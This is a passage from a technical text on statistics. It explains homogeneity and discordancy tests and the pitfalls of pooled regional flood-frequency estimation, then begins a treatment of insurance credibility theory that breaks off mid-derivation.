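The matrix A describes how much the three ratios vary and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse puts the ratios on a common scale and gives extra weight to unusual combinations. If L-CV and L-skewness tend to rise together across the pool, a site with a high L-CV and a low L-skewness gets a large D even when neither value is unusual alone.

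D always averages 1 over the pool, and no site can have a D above (N − 1)/3. The bound exists because an unusual site also contributes to A, which increases the spread that D compares it with. With four sites the bound is 1, so every site has D = 1 regardless of its flood record. The bound is 1.33 with five sites and 3 with ten.

R Documentation's *Homogeneity tests* repeats Hosking and Wallis's advice to treat a site as discordant if D is at least 3 in a pool of 15 or more sites. Smaller pools have lower critical values, but these are close to the maximum possible D. For five sites, both values are 1.33, so D is nearly useless in a pool as small as the five invented rivers.

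A high D is a reason to look for a copying error, a relocated gauge or a new dam. It doesn't by itself justify dropping the site, because one very large flood can give an accurate record an unusual L-skewness. If the other rivers could have had such a flood too, removing the record would bias the growth curve downwards.

### The heterogeneity measure H

H compares the spread of L-CV between the sites with the spread that chance would produce if they all shared one growth curve. The analyst first calculates the pooled L-CV, t_R, weighted by record length, and then the weighted standard deviation of the site values around it:

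V = √[Σ n_i (t_i − t_R)² / Σ n_i],

where t_i is the L-CV of site i and n_i its number of years.

The next step is to find out how large V would be by chance. The analyst fits a kappa distribution to the pooled L-CV, L-skewness and L-kurtosis. The kappa has four parameters and includes the GEV and several other flood distributions as special cases, so the analyst does not yet have to choose among them. A computer draws an artificial record for every site from this single distribution, with the same number of years as the real record, and calculates V for the artificial pool. After about 500 repetitions the simulated values have a mean μ_V and a standard deviation σ_V, and

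H = (V − μ_V)/σ_V.

Hosking and Wallis call a pool "acceptably homogeneous" if H is below 1, "possibly heterogeneous" from 1 to 2, and "definitely heterogeneous" at 2 or above.

For the five invented rivers, the weighted L-CV is 0.241 and V is 0.0316. In place of the simulation, a large-sample approximation is close enough to show the arithmetic. For a GEV with these ratios, the standard error of a sample L-CV is about 0.18/√n. This gives μ_V = 0.0239 and σ_V = 0.0087, so

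H = (0.0316 − 0.0239)/0.0087 = 0.9.

The pool narrowly passes the test, even though the separate fits gave 100-year factors from 2.14 to 4.33. Passing means only that five rivers with the same growth curve could easily produce L-CVs this scattered. Rivers with moderately different curves could also produce them.

The same approximation shows how much real variation raises H to 2. In each row below, the pooled L-CV is about 0.24 and the sites are independent.

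| Pool | True standard deviation of L-CV at which H is typically 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 rivers, 20 to 60 years each | 0.037 |
| 20 rivers, 40 years each | 0.024 |
| 20 rivers, 160 years each | 0.012 |

The same value of H can therefore correspond to very different amounts of real variation. Requena, Chebana and Ouarda (2017), in *Heterogeneity measures in hydrological frequency analysis*, object to using H to rank pools partly because it tends to be low in pools with few sites, even when the sites differ. The dependence on record length is easier to defend, because smaller differences between sites make pooling a mistake when records are long.

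### Why H is not a significance test

H has the form of a significance test. If V is roughly normal, a pool of identical rivers has a 5% chance of giving an H above 1.64, and some hydrologists reject pools at that level. Hosking and Wallis advised against this because the 5% figure is accurate only if the floods really follow a kappa distribution and are independent from year to year and from site to site.

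Hosking and Wallis also thought that "a test of exact homogeneity is of little interest", because a moderately heterogeneous pool can still give better flood estimates than a single record. No two real rivers have exactly the same growth curve, so with enough data a test would reject every pool. They set their cut-offs by weighing the error caused by differences between sites against the precision that the larger pool adds.

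Masselot, Chebana and Ouarda (2015), in *Fast and direct nonparametric procedures in the L-moment homogeneity test*, consider the cut-offs poorly justified and want a proper test. They also object to fitting a distribution at this stage, because the check is meant to decide whether the analyst may fit one distribution to the pool. The kappa fit also sometimes fails to converge.

Their alternative keeps V but drops the kappa distribution. The test repeatedly shuffles the observed floods among the sites at random and recalculates V each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled pools whose V exceeds that of the real pool. In simulations, this permutation test and a similar bootstrap test, which draws floods with replacement, detected heterogeneity more often than the original test. In a case study, the methods gave consistent results for flood volumes but conflicting results for flood peaks.

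Shuffling removes a doubtful assumption and usefully increases the test's power. But the p-value still measures the evidence that the rivers differ at all, and the analyst needs to know whether they differ enough to spoil the estimate. Hosking and Wallis's cut-offs are rough, but they address that question.

### Differences that the tests miss

H compares rivers only on L-CV. A pool made up of two groups of rivers with the same L-CV but L-skewness of 0.20 and 0.30 would normally pass, although with an L-CV of 0.25 their 1,000-year floods are 3.94 and 5.71 times the median. Hosking and Wallis also defined H2, which combines L-CV with L-skewness, and H3, which combines L-skewness with L-kurtosis. (The ordinary H is then called H1.) But in short records the standard error of L-skewness is roughly three times that of L-CV, so noise hides most real differences. Hosking and Wallis found that H2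 and H3 rarely exceed 2 even for grossly heterogeneous pools. Later researchers have developed separate tests for equal tail shape.

Strong skewness weakens H1 too. Viglione, Laio and Claps (2007), in *A comparison of homogeneity tests for regional frequency analysis*, simulated pools with different numbers of sites, record lengths, parent distributions and degrees of heterogeneity. L-moment tests were more powerful when the floods were only slightly skewed, and rank tests were better when the skewness was high. The corresponding rule in R Documentation is to use H1 if the pooled L-skewness is below 0.23 and the bootstrap Anderson-Darling test if it is above.

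The Anderson-Darling test compares whole distributions. Let F_i(x) be the share of site i's rescaled floods that do not exceed x, and let G(x) be the same share for the pool. The statistic is

Σ_i n_i ∫ [F_i(x) − G(x)]² / {G(x)[1 − G(x)]} dG(x).

The denominator is small where G is near 0 or 1, so differences in the tails count more than equal differences in the middle. The published critical values are wrong for this use because dividing each record by its own index flood makes the records more alike than independent samples would be. The bootstrap corrects for this by drawing artificial records from the pooled data, dividing each by its own index flood, and recalculating the statistic to see what values to expect.

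For a GEV, an L-skewness of 0.23 corresponds to a shape parameter of about −0.09, which gives only a moderately heavy tail. H1 is therefore a poor choice for many of the rivers where extreme floods are most dangerous and a pool's growth curve matters most.

Correlation between sites causes a different problem. Lilienthal, Fried and Schumann (2016), in *Homogeneity testing for skewed and cross-correlated data in regional flood frequency analysis*, point out that the standard procedure assumes independent sites. Rivers that flood in the same storms tend to have sample L-CVs that are all high or all low, so the values scatter less around their average than the simulation assumes, and V is too small for the μ_V and σ_V it is compared with.

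Correlation between sites lowers H. In the pool of 20 rivers with 40 years each, suppose the chance errors of the L-CVs have a correlation of 0.3, which would require a stronger correlation between the floods themselves. If the rivers are identical, H averages about −1 instead of 0. If their true L-CVs have a standard deviation of 0.024, H falls from 2 to about 1.2, and a pool that should have failed is rated only "possibly heterogeneous". A strongly negative H is a warning that the sites are correlated, or that someone chose them using their flood records.

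Lilienthal and colleagues replace the simulation that treats sites as independent with one that uses copulas, functions that describe the dependence between variables separately from each variable's distribution. They also use trimmed L-moments, which give less weight to the most extreme observations. In his dissertation, Lilienthal reports that these changes help the test detect differences among sites when skewness is medium to high and when sites are correlated, and make it less sensitive to outliers. Trimming is a drawback when the question is whether rivers differ in their largest floods.

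### The Irish pools

Das and Cunnane built their 85 Irish pools as regions of influence, using the distance described above and at least 500 station-years per pool. The records were 17 to 55 years long. To set the 95% limits for a pool, they simulated GEV records with the pool's average L-CV and record length. The width of the limits depends on the tail shape, so they counted the members outside the limits for three values of the shape parameter.

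| Members outside the 95% limits | Pools, shape −0.05 | Pools, shape 0 | Pools, shape +0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 25 | 23 |
| More than 3 | 34 | 44 | 47 |

In the paper's abstract, 44 pools have three or more members outside, but in its table those 44 have more than three, and another 25 have exactly three. The correct count for shape 0 is therefore 69 of 85. Das and Cunnane recommend against treating a pool with more than two members outside as homogeneous, and about four fifths of the Irish pools fail that standard.

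Chance would put an average of 0.7 members outside the limits in a typical pool of 14. A weakness of the method is that it uses the same limits for every record in a pool, regardless of length. If the average record is 36.5 years, a 17-year record from a typical river would fall outside about 18% of the time, and a 55-year record less than 2% of the time. This can explain an occasional member outside the limits, but in the 44 worst pools between 25% and 55% of the members were outside. Correlation between the rivers can't explain such high percentages either, because it would tend to reduce the scatter.

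The two heterogeneity measures gave very different results for the same pools. H1 was below 2 in only 5% of them, so 95% were "definitely heterogeneous" by Hosking and Wallis's standard. The Flood Estimation Handbook recommends H2 over H1, because fitting a growth curve requires L-skewness as well as L-CV, and it classes a pool as heterogeneous from 2 to 4 and strongly heterogeneous only above 4. By that standard, 38% of the Irish pools were acceptable and 14% were strongly heterogeneous. H1 rose as the range of L-CVs in a pool widened, but H2 did not. The more favourable H2 results therefore seem to reflect the weakness of the measure more than any real similarity between the rivers.

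In 27 pools the target station was outside the limits. This is worse than having another member outside them, because the pool is meant to describe the target. One example is a station on the River Flurry, whose catchment of 46 square kilometres was among the smallest in the study. Eight of the 17 members of its pool were outside the limits. H1 was 7.66, but H2 was 2.82, which is not strongly heterogeneous under the Handbook's criteria. Eleven of the other members had larger catchments and only five had smaller ones. The Flurry had the highest L-CV and L-skewness in the pool, so the shared growth curve would probably underestimate its rare floods.

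Das and Cunnane looked for causes in the other 26 cases. Eight target stations had an exceptionally large or small catchment, three had unusual rainfall, three had an unusual baseflow index, and five had lakes or reservoirs that strongly dampened their floods. The other seven had no obvious single cause. An engineer can spot an unusual catchment before building a pool, but in those seven cases the problem was visible only in the flood record, which an ungauged river lacks.

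Requena and colleagues tested several measures on simulated data to find a better way to compare pools. One was the percentage of sites whose interval excludes the pooled L-CV. It resembles the Irish count, but each site has its own interval, which allows for differences in record length. This measure performed well, but the Gini index of the sites' L-CVs performed best. The index is half the average difference between two sites' L-CVs, divided by the mean L-CV. For the five invented rivers it is 0.025/0.25 = 0.10. It requires no assumed distribution and cannot be negative. However, it does not subtract the variation due to chance, so a pool of short records will score higher than an equally uniform pool of long ones.

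### Letting the flood data choose the groups

Dupuis, Engelke and Trapin (2022), in *Modeling Panels of Extremes*, form groups from the floods themselves, which the Handbook advises against. Their algorithm randomly assigns stations to a fixed number of groups and fits a GEV model to each group. In the flood application, the location and scale parameters depend on latitude and on the catchment's size, altitude and slope, and the shape parameter is constant within a group. The algorithm then moves each station to the group whose model makes its floods most probable, refits the models, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

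The analyst repeats this for different numbers of groups and picks the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + ln(number of observations) × (number of parameters).

More groups always allow a closer fit, and the last term charges for the extra parameters.

Dupuis and colleagues applied the method to 50 years of annual floods at 31 stations in the upper Danube basin. In 2015, Asadi, Davison and Engelke divided these stations into four groups by hand, using their knowledge of the region. The algorithm chose two groups. This model had a lower BIC than the four-group model, a single group or 31 separate fits. Stations on the same river tended to fall into the same group, although the method did not require this. Before fitting, Dupuis and colleagues deleted 80% of the observations at six stations. In the examples they show, the two-group model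 matched the deleted floods well, while separate fits to the remaining ten or so years fitted the tail poorly.

In a financial example from the same paper, grouping by ready-made labels gave a worse BIC than no grouping at all. For the largest annual losses of 48 US industry portfolios over 69 years, a single pooled model had a log-likelihood of −4,225. Splitting the portfolios into five official industry classes raised it only to −4,200, while four groups chosen by the algorithm raised it to −4,065. Each group has five parameters, so the BIC, where lower is better, is about 8,490 for the single pool, 8,602 for the official classes and 8,293 for the algorithm's groups.

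The comparison favours the algorithm somewhat, because the BIC penalises each group's parameters but not the freedom to move records between groups. A search over many possible assignments can improve the fit by fitting chance differences, as sorting the 60 identical rivers did. Simulations by Dupuis and colleagues only partly address this concern. They created 24 records in four true groups and checked how often the BIC chose four. With independent records, it did so in 24% of trials with 10 years of data, 78% with 20 years and every trial with 50 years. Correlation between the records improved the success rate at 10 and 20 years but made the estimates of high quantiles worse. Because every simulation had four true groups, the results don't show how often the method would split a uniform pool.

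The simulated groups were also easy to tell apart because they differed greatly in how location depended on the explanatory variables. Their tail shapes differed less, ranging only from moderately heavy to somewhat heavier. An index-flood analysis removes differences in typical flood size before pooling and needs groups of rivers with the same spread and tail shape. The simulations don't show that 20 or even 50 years of data would be enough to identify such groups.

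Asadi and colleagues combine the two approaches. They pool the sites with the most similar catchment features, but use flood data to choose how to weight the features and how many sites to include. The procedure fits a regional GEV model to the pool produced by each of many combinations of weights and pool size, and keeps the combination that best reproduces the high quantiles at the gauged members. To limit overfitting, it sets minimum values for the weights and the pool size. Because membership depends only on features, the method also works for an ungauged river. They tested it on 68 stations in the Swiss part of the Rhine basin, treating each station in turn as ungauged. This is a stricter test than checking the fit to the floods that determined the weights.

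## How pooled flood estimates go wrong

A carefully chosen pool can still give a wrong flood estimate. Its rivers may differ too much or flood in the same storms, and its records may mix floods with different causes. A flood may exceed anything in the pool, and floods may change over time. Some of these problems push the estimate too high or too low, while others only make it less certain than it looks.

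### Rivers that differ too much

Hosking and Wallis simulated pools of 15 rivers, each with 30 years of data, to find out how much the rivers in a pool can safely differ. Each river's floods followed a GEV distribution. The L-CV and L-skewness both averaged 0.25 across the pool and rose in equal steps from the first river to the last. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated flood, as a percentage of the true flood, averaged over the 15 rivers.

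| Range of L-CV and L-skewness across the pool | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical rivers) | 9.2 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| 0.10 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 23.0 |
| 0.15 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 30.1 |
| 0.20 | 12.7 | 24.4 | 37.9 |
| 0.25 | 14.3 | 29.4 | 46.2 |
| Own record only | 11.8 | 27 | 57 |

For the 10-year flood, a river's own record gives a better estimate than the pool once the range passes about 0.15. For the 100-year flood this happens between 0.20 and 0.25, and for the 1,000-year flood the pooled estimate is still better at 0.25. Even at a range of 0.10, the 100-year growth factor is 48% higher for the last river than for the first. Pooling can still give the better estimate despite such large differences because 30 years of data are a very poor basis for estimating a 100-year flood.

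Pooling's advantage shrinks as records get longer. At a range of 0.10, doubling the records to 60 years cuts the pooled error for the 100-year flood only from 15.7% to 13.6%, because most of that error is bias. The error of a single record falls roughly with the square root of its length. For the 10-year flood, Hosking and Wallis estimate that a single record becomes as accurate as pooling at about 100 years of data (the book first printed 40, corrected in its errata). Extending their figures by the same square-root rule gives roughly 150 years for the 100-year flood and nearly 300 for the 1,000-year flood.

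Lettenmaier and colleagues found that the region's average coefficient of variation had the most effect on how well pooled estimates performed. Where that coefficient is high, as it may be in arid regions, they preferred a variant that lets the higher-order statistics differ between sites, although the choice also depended on record length.

These break-even points are averages over a pool, but an engineer usually cares about one river. In the pool with a range of 0.10, the shared curve overestimates the first river's 100-year flood by roughly 20% and underestimates the last river's by nearly as much. In another simulated pool, of rivers with low year-to-year variability, the three rivers at one end got better estimates from their own records, even for the 1,000-year flood. Hosking and Wallis conclude that anyone interested in a particular site should make sure it is not markedly atypical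 of its pool.

The heterogeneity measure H detects only some of these differences. When sites differ only in L-CV, over a range of 0.15, the pooled error for the 100-year flood is about 16% and H averages 3.4. When they differ only in L-skewness, over a range of 0.30, the error is also about 16%, but H averages 0.5. Hosking and Wallis doubt that real rivers often differ in L-skewness while having the same L-CV.

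When both ratios vary, the pool estimates the 100-year flood better than a single 30-year record does until H averages about 6, far above the cut-off of 2. Hosking and Wallis kept the cut-off anyway, to prompt analysts to look for a better way to group the rivers. Because a better grouping may exist, a high H does not oblige an analyst to go back to single records.

### One storm, many gauges

A storm that floods one river usually floods its neighbours too, so the records in a pool are not independent. A single exceptional storm may appear in ten of them and raise the whole growth curve, and the curve may be too low if no such storm occurred while the records were kept. This dependence therefore adds little bias, but it makes the estimate more variable than one from the same number of independent station-years.

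Asadi, Davison and Engelke (2015), in *Extremes on River Networks*, describe two sources of this dependence among 31 gauges in the upper Danube basin. Nearby catchments receive the same rain, and water that passes one gauge later passes the next one downstream. The distance between the centres of two gauges' catchments explained much more of the dependence than the straight-line distance between the gauges, which explained little. Pairs in which one gauge was downstream of the other were generally more dependent than other pairs.

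Their measure of dependence is the extremal coefficient θ, which runs from 1 for complete dependence to 2 for independence. If each of two rivers stays below its own 100-year flood with probability 0.99, then

P(both stay below) = 0.99^θ.

With θ = 1.5 this is 0.985, so both rivers exceed their 100-year floods in about 0.5% of years. About half the years with a 100-year flood on one river therefore also have one on the other, compared with 1% if the rivers were independent.

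Hosking and Wallis first measured how much this increases the error of a pooled estimate in 1988, and repeated some of the experiments in their book. They placed 15 sites at random in a square and let the correlation between two sites' floods fall exponentially with distance. The next table shows their results for identical rivers with 30 years of data each. The last two columns convert the errors into the equivalent amount of independent data, assuming that error shrinks with the square root of the number of sites, which is close to what they found for independent sites.

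| Median correlation between sites | Error of the 100-year growth factor (%) | Equivalent independent sites | Equivalent station-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 15 | 450 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 230 |
| 0.4 | 10.1 | 4.8 | 140 |
| 0.6 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 54 |

The row for 0.2 is the most realistic for Britain, because Hosking and Wallis found a similar pattern of correlations in British annual floods. At that level, 500 station-years give about as much information on the 100-year growth factor as 250 independent ones. The 5T rule treats station-years as independent, so a pool that just satisfies it for a 100-year flood is effectively half the recommended size.

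The effective number of independent sites depends on what is being estimated. For the 100-year flood itself, which also depends on the site's own index flood, Hosking and Wallis estimate that 15 sites with a median correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to about four independent sites if the rivers are identical and five or six if they differ. Published formulas for this number seemed seriously inaccurate to them. They also found that adding sites from the same area eventually contributes almost nothing, because the new gauges record the same storms.

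Dependence is the lesser problem in these simulations. When the rivers differ by a range of 0.10, a median correlation of 0.2 raises the error in the 100-year flood estimate from 15.7% to 17.3%. But this ranking relies on modeling dependence with correlated normal variables. Hosking and Wallis (1988) also tried data in which extreme years were more strongly linked than average ones, and the estimates were less accurate. Real storms may well behave like that, but it is hard to tell from short records.

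When sites in a pool are dependent, their record floods tend to fall in the same few years, and H is sometimes strongly negative. Analysts usually keep the estimate and widen its error bars. To work out the error bars, they simulate floods with a specified correlation between each pair of sites, apply the whole pooling procedure to them, and repeat this many times to see how much the estimates vary.

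### Floods with different causes

Annual maxima put the largest flood of each year into one list, whatever caused it. If two independent causes A and B can each produce the year's largest flood, the probability that the year stays below a level x is

F(x) = F_A(x) × F_B(x).

Suppose floods from ordinary storms on a river follow a Gumbel distribution with a location of 100 cubic metres per second and a scale of 25. Alone, these storms give a 10-year flood of 156 and a 100-year flood of 215. Suppose a hurricane also strikes in one year out of 20 and produces a flood of at least 100, with an average of 250 and an exponential tail. The 10-year flood rises only to 166, but the 100-year flood rises to 342, and a flood of 215 becomes a 30-year flood. About one 30-year record in five would contain no hurricane, and an analyst who fitted a curve to such a record would have no reason to suspect that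 it was missing a source of large floods.

Hurricane Agnes caused the 1972 flood on Western Run in Maryland, so that flood may belong to a different population from the rest of the river's record. Pooling helps in such cases if hurricanes can reach every river in the pool, because some of the records will include a hurricane flood. If the pool mixes exposed and sheltered rivers, the shared curve will be too low for the exposed rivers and too high for the sheltered ones.

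The causes of floods differ widely across Europe. *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments* (Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues, 2023) compares the largest floods measured in five climatic regions. For a catchment of 1,000 square kilometres, the upper limit of the observed floods is 5.26 cubic metres per second per square kilometre in the Mediterranean region, where intense rainstorms cause the floods, and 1.37 in the Boreal region of northern Europe, where floods typically come from snowmelt. Doubling the catchment area lowers the limit by about a third in the Mediterranean region but only 5% in the Boreal region, because rainstorms are local and snow melts over wide areas at once.

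Geology can have a similar effect. Ahilan, O'Sullivan and Bruen (2012), in *Influences on flood frequency distributions in Irish river catchments*, tested whether floods at 143 stations with more than 25 years of data followed a Gumbel distribution, the usual choice in Ireland for estimates from a single gauge. The Gumbel fitted 95 stations, while 39 had a bounded tail and nine had a heavy one. Seven of the nine are close together in the west, on karst, a limestone landscape that drains largely underground. Ahilan and colleagues suggest that voids in the rock absorb much of a small or moderate flood, but once groundwater has filled them, the rest of the rain runs off over the surface, which makes large floods disproportionately large.

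The Gumbel curve gave 100-year floods up to 37% lower than the three-parameter GEV at stations with a heavy tail, and up to 27% higher at stations with a bounded tail. Both curves were fitted to the same single record at each station, and the GEV estimate is also uncertain. In Hosking and Wallis's simulations, its error for a 100-year flood from 30 years of data was 27%. The largest gap among many stations is probably partly due to chance.

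Ahilan and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the pattern. If every river had a Gumbel distribution, their test would wrongly classify about six of the 143 stations as heavy-tailed and three as bounded. The 39 bounded stations they found are therefore strong evidence against chance, but the nine heavy-tailed ones are weak evidence on their own. In a second simulation, they placed seven stations at random on a grid, and all seven formed one cluster less than 0.1% of the time. But neighbouring gauges record the same storms, so a single exceptional event could make several of them look heavy-tailed together. The simulation does not account for this, so the karst explanation rests more on the physical argument than on the 0.1% figure.

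Floodplain storage is the likely cause of the bounded tails. Rivers with bounded tails have gentler slopes than the Gumbel rivers, averaging 2.7 metres per kilometre compared with 3.8, although that difference reached only 85% confidence. Their catchments also have more river sediment and more pasture. Lakes made no detectable difference, although they were the more obvious candidate.

Tails can differ even along one river. An earlier conference paper, Ahilan, O'Sullivan and Bruen (2012), in *Influences on Flood Frequency Distribution in Irish Catchments*, lists two gauges on the River Clare. The first has 44 years of data and a GEV shape of −0.236. To test whether this could be a Gumbel river, whose shape would be zero, the paper calculates

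Z = shape × √(years/0.5635) = −0.236 × √(44/0.5635) = −2.09,

which is just beyond the usual 5% limit of −1.96. The Gumbel curve gives this gauge a 100-year flood of 177 cubic metres per second and the GEV gives 210, with a standard error of 27. The other gauge has 26 years of data and a shape of +0.526, a strongly bounded tail.

Pooling just these two records by averaging their L-CVs and L-skewnesses with equal weights gives a bounded curve with a shape of about +0.11 and a 100-year flood of 152 at the first gauge. That flood estimate is 28% below the gauge's own GEV estimate and also below the Gumbel estimate. A real pool would include more records, but Ahilan and colleagues warn that floodplain rivers can contaminate the growth curves of other rivers in the same way.

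Pooling more records does not correct the bias from fitting the wrong form of distribution. When Hosking and Wallis fitted a Gumbel distribution to rivers with an L-skewness of 0.25, they underestimated the 1,000-year flood by an average of 22.1% from single records and 22.4% from a pool of 15. Pooling removed most of the random error but did not reduce the bias. Lettenmaier and colleagues likewise found that two-parameter distributions work well when their form is right but can be badly biased when it is wrong.

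One remedy is to fit a more flexible curve. The four-parameter kappa distribution cut the average bias in the 1,000-year flood to −3.5% and had a total error of 17.2%, compared with 23.6% for the Gumbel. The correct distribution had an error of 14.6%, but an analyst does not know which distribution is correct. The other remedy is to classify each flood by cause, fit the causes separately and multiply the results as in the formula above. This addresses the problem directly, but it works only if someone has recorded the causes, and it divides short records into even shorter ones. It may be worth the effort if a plot of the ranked floods bends upward, or if the large floods come in a different season from the small ones.

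### Floods larger than any in the pool

A pool of 500 independent station-years has only a 39% chance of including a 1,000-year flood. If correlation between stations reduces the pool to the equivalent of 250 independent station-years, the chance is 22%. Most pools of the recommended size therefore contain no such flood, and the upper end of the growth curve is an extrapolation from smaller floods.

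In July 2021, floods on tributaries of the Rhine and on rivers in the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg reached up to four times the largest flow on record in the region. They killed almost 200 people and caused more than $40 billion of damage. According to Bertola and colleagues, adding the records of neighbouring catchments rarely makes the data much more likely to include such a flood. Those records contain few exceptional storms for the same reason that the river's own record does.

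Bertola and colleagues propose pooling more widely. They collected annual floods from 8,023 European gauges, with an average of 51 years of data each, and asked whether floods that surprised people locally would have surprised someone who knew the continent's records. They defined a megaflood as a flood after 1999, at a gauge with at least 20 earlier years of data, that broke the local record. It also had to be far larger than most of that river's floods and have an estimated return period at least three times that of the second-largest flood. They found 510 megafloods in 498 catchments.

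For each megaflood they discarded all data from the year it happened onwards. They then selected "donor" catchments from the same climatic region that resembled the target in area, average flood and coefficient of variation, leaving outliers out of the comparison. From the donors' largest floods they drew an envelope curve,

log(peak flow per square kilometre) = a + b × log(catchment area),

taking the slope b from the whole region and setting a just high enough that no donor flood lay above the line. Three of the results are below, with flows in cubic metres per second per square kilometre.

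| River and year | Catchment area (km²) | Donor catchments | Megaflood | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamp, Austria, 2002 | 622 | 824 | 0.74 | 1.68 |
| Derwent, Cumbria, 2009 | 363 | 196 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Ahr, Germany, 2021 | 746 | 590 | 0.80 | 1.57 |

The 2009 flood on the Cumbrian Derwent was 58% larger than the previous record, set in 2005, and a flood in 2015 exceeded it by another 11%. Both were well below the envelope, because similar catchments in Norway had already had much larger floods. For the Ahr, the donors closest to the envelope included rivers in Romania, Bulgaria, Serbia and France, all of which had record-breaking floods before 2021.

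Across the whole study, 95.5% of the megafloods stayed below their envelopes. The other 4.5%, about 23 floods, exceeded limits drawn from a very large pool. An envelope moves up to include any flood that exceeds it, so it only summarizes the floods recorded so far.

The 95.5% alone doesn't show that the envelope is accurate, because a high enough envelope would contain every flood. Enlarging the donor group can only raise the envelope, and when Bertola and colleagues relaxed their similarity criterion, the share of megafloods below it increased. A stricter measure is how close the envelope came to the size of the floods. Only 9.6% of the megafloods were between 75% and 150% of the envelope value, and at least 85% were less than three quarters of it. The method showed that these floods were possible, but it usually overstated their size by a wide margin.

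There is better evidence that the donors were similar. The largest donor floods tended to come at the same time of year as the megafloods, which suggests the same processes caused them. The overall result also changed little when Bertola and colleagues gave the features different weights or redrew the climatic regions.

An envelope has no return period, so it cannot replace a growth curve. Bertola and colleagues describe it as a possible worst case, too large for designing most flood defences but suitable for emergency planning and for checking the safety of very large dams. Their study does support looking for similar rivers far away. A flood in Romania and a flood in Germany seldom come from the same storm, so distant rivers add independent evidence that neighbouring rivers cannot, though searching farther away also raises the risk of including rivers that are not really similar.

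### Floods that change over time

All of these methods treat a flood from 1970 as evidence about floods today. Ahilan and colleagues defend this assumption for Ireland because national studies found no widespread effect of climate change or human activity on annual floods there, and because less than 5% of the land is built up in almost all the catchments they used. The assumption is harder to defend for rivers downstream of growing cities, or in parts of western Europe where floods have been getting larger.

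Suppose all floods on a river have grown steadily by 20% over the period of record. The average index flood for the period is then about 8% below its current value, so every flood estimate based on it is also about 8% too low. With the growth curve of the five invented rivers, the estimated 100-year flood would be a 60-year flood today.

Pooling cannot correct this if the other rivers have changed in the same way, and the homogeneity tests are unlikely to reveal it. A 20% rise over the whole record increases a typical L-CV by only about 1%, and if every river has the same trend, the L-CVs stay as similar as before. An analyst can look for a trend in the original flows in date order, because L-moments ignore the order. If there is a trend, the analyst can let the index flood vary with time or use only recent years. Both add uncertainty, since the trend is estimated from a short record, and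 discarding old data loses some of the record length that pooling was meant to supply.

Bertola and colleagues compared envelopes for 1961–1990 and 1991–2020. The later ones were slightly lower in most of Europe, except in the Atlantic and Mediterranean regions. When they repeated the prediction exercise within each period, the envelopes contained 92% of the megafloods in the first and 93.7% in the second. The largest floods have thus changed little over time compared with how much they vary from place to place. This supports using a continental envelope, but a change too small to matter at that scale could still matter a good deal for one river's 100-year flood. The study also cannot be used to determine whether megafloods are becoming more frequent.

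## How insurers weight a class's own record against the rest

Each year, an insurer must decide how much a class's recent claims should change its premium. If the machine shops it covers had twice as many accidents as expected, they may be more dangerous than the insurer thought, or they may have had bad luck. Bichsel's *Experience Rating in Subsets of Risks* describes this problem for any insurer that divides its policies by profession, region or some other feature into subsets that differ but are each too small to support their own premium.

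The usual answer is a weighted average,

premium = Z × (class's own average) + (1 − Z) × (portfolio average),

where Z, the credibility factor, lies between 0 and 1. "Premium" here means the pure premium, the expected cost of claims per unit of exposure, before expenses and profit. Exposure measures how much insurance the class had, for instance in policy years or payroll. The methods below differ in how they choose Z.

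### Full credibility above a threshold

American actuaries first asked when a class's own record was good enough to stand alone. In 1914 Mowbray, in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary*, called a pure premium dependable if it had a high probability of lying within a chosen margin of the true value. Suppose a worker has a certain kind of accident with probability q in a year. For a 90% chance of coming within a fraction k of the truth, the insurer needs about

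n = 2 × (1.16/k)² × (1 − q)/q

workers. With a 10% margin, Mowbray needed 4,605 workers for temporary disability (q = 0.0552) and 448,264 for fatal accidents (q = 0.0006). Either group would have roughly 250 to 270 accidents a year, so the requirement is really a number of claims.

Longley-Cook, in *An Introduction to Credibility Theory*, gives 1,082 claims as a common standard, enough for a 90% chance of being within 5%. A class with that many claims gets Z = 1, and its premium then depends on nothing else. Smaller classes usually get

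Z = √(claims/1,082),

so 271 claims earn a weight of one half.

This method, which Arthur Bailey named limited-fluctuation credibility, depends only on the noise in the class's own claims and does not account for how well the portfolio average describes the class. A class with 100 claims has a Z of only 0.30, although the standard error of its claim rate is about 10%. If true rates differ tenfold between classes, the rule puts 70% of the weight on a portfolio average that may be several times too high or too low for that class. The portfolio average is the better estimate for every class when all true rates are the same, yet the rule gives it no weight for a class with 1,082 claims. In *A Bayesian View of Credibility*, Mayerson makes the related objection that the method treats the existing rate as fixed when that rate is itself uncertain.

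In 1918 Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, had already allowed for these differences. He was weighing a single employer's record against its class, which is the same problem one level down. If the true hazards of the employers cluster tightly around the class average, an unusual record is probably chance, and if they are widely spread, it probably reflects a real difference. After several approximations he arrived at

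Z = expected claims/(expected claims + K),

with no threshold at which Z reaches 1. In theory K depends on how widely the true hazards vary, but Whitney thought it impractical to measure this for every class and left K to judgement. Longley-Cook shows that a rescaled version of this curve stays within 0.07 of the square-root rule, so the choice of curve matters less than the choice of K.

### Bühlmann's derivation

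Bühlmann derived K from two variances. In his model each class has a risk parameter θ that nobody observes. It determines the mean μ(θ) and the variance σ²(θ) of the class's claims in a year. Given θ, the claims of different years, X_1 to X_n, are independent and follow the same distribution. The parameter varies from class to class as if each class had drawn it at random from a common distribution. Three numbers then describe the portfolio:

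m = E[μ(θ)], the portfolio mean

W = E[σ²(θ)], the within-variance

B = Var[μ(θ)], the between-variance.

Let X̄ be the class's average over n years. The actuary wants the numbers a and b that make a + bX̄ the best estimate of μ(θ), in the sense of the smallest expected squared error. The error splits into two parts:

a + bX̄ − μ(θ) = b[X̄ − μ(θ)] + [a − (1 − b)μ(θ)].

The first part is chance variation in the class's record, and averages zero whatever θ is. The second part depends only on θ. The two are therefore uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to

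b²W/n + (1 − b)²B + [a − (1 − b)m]².

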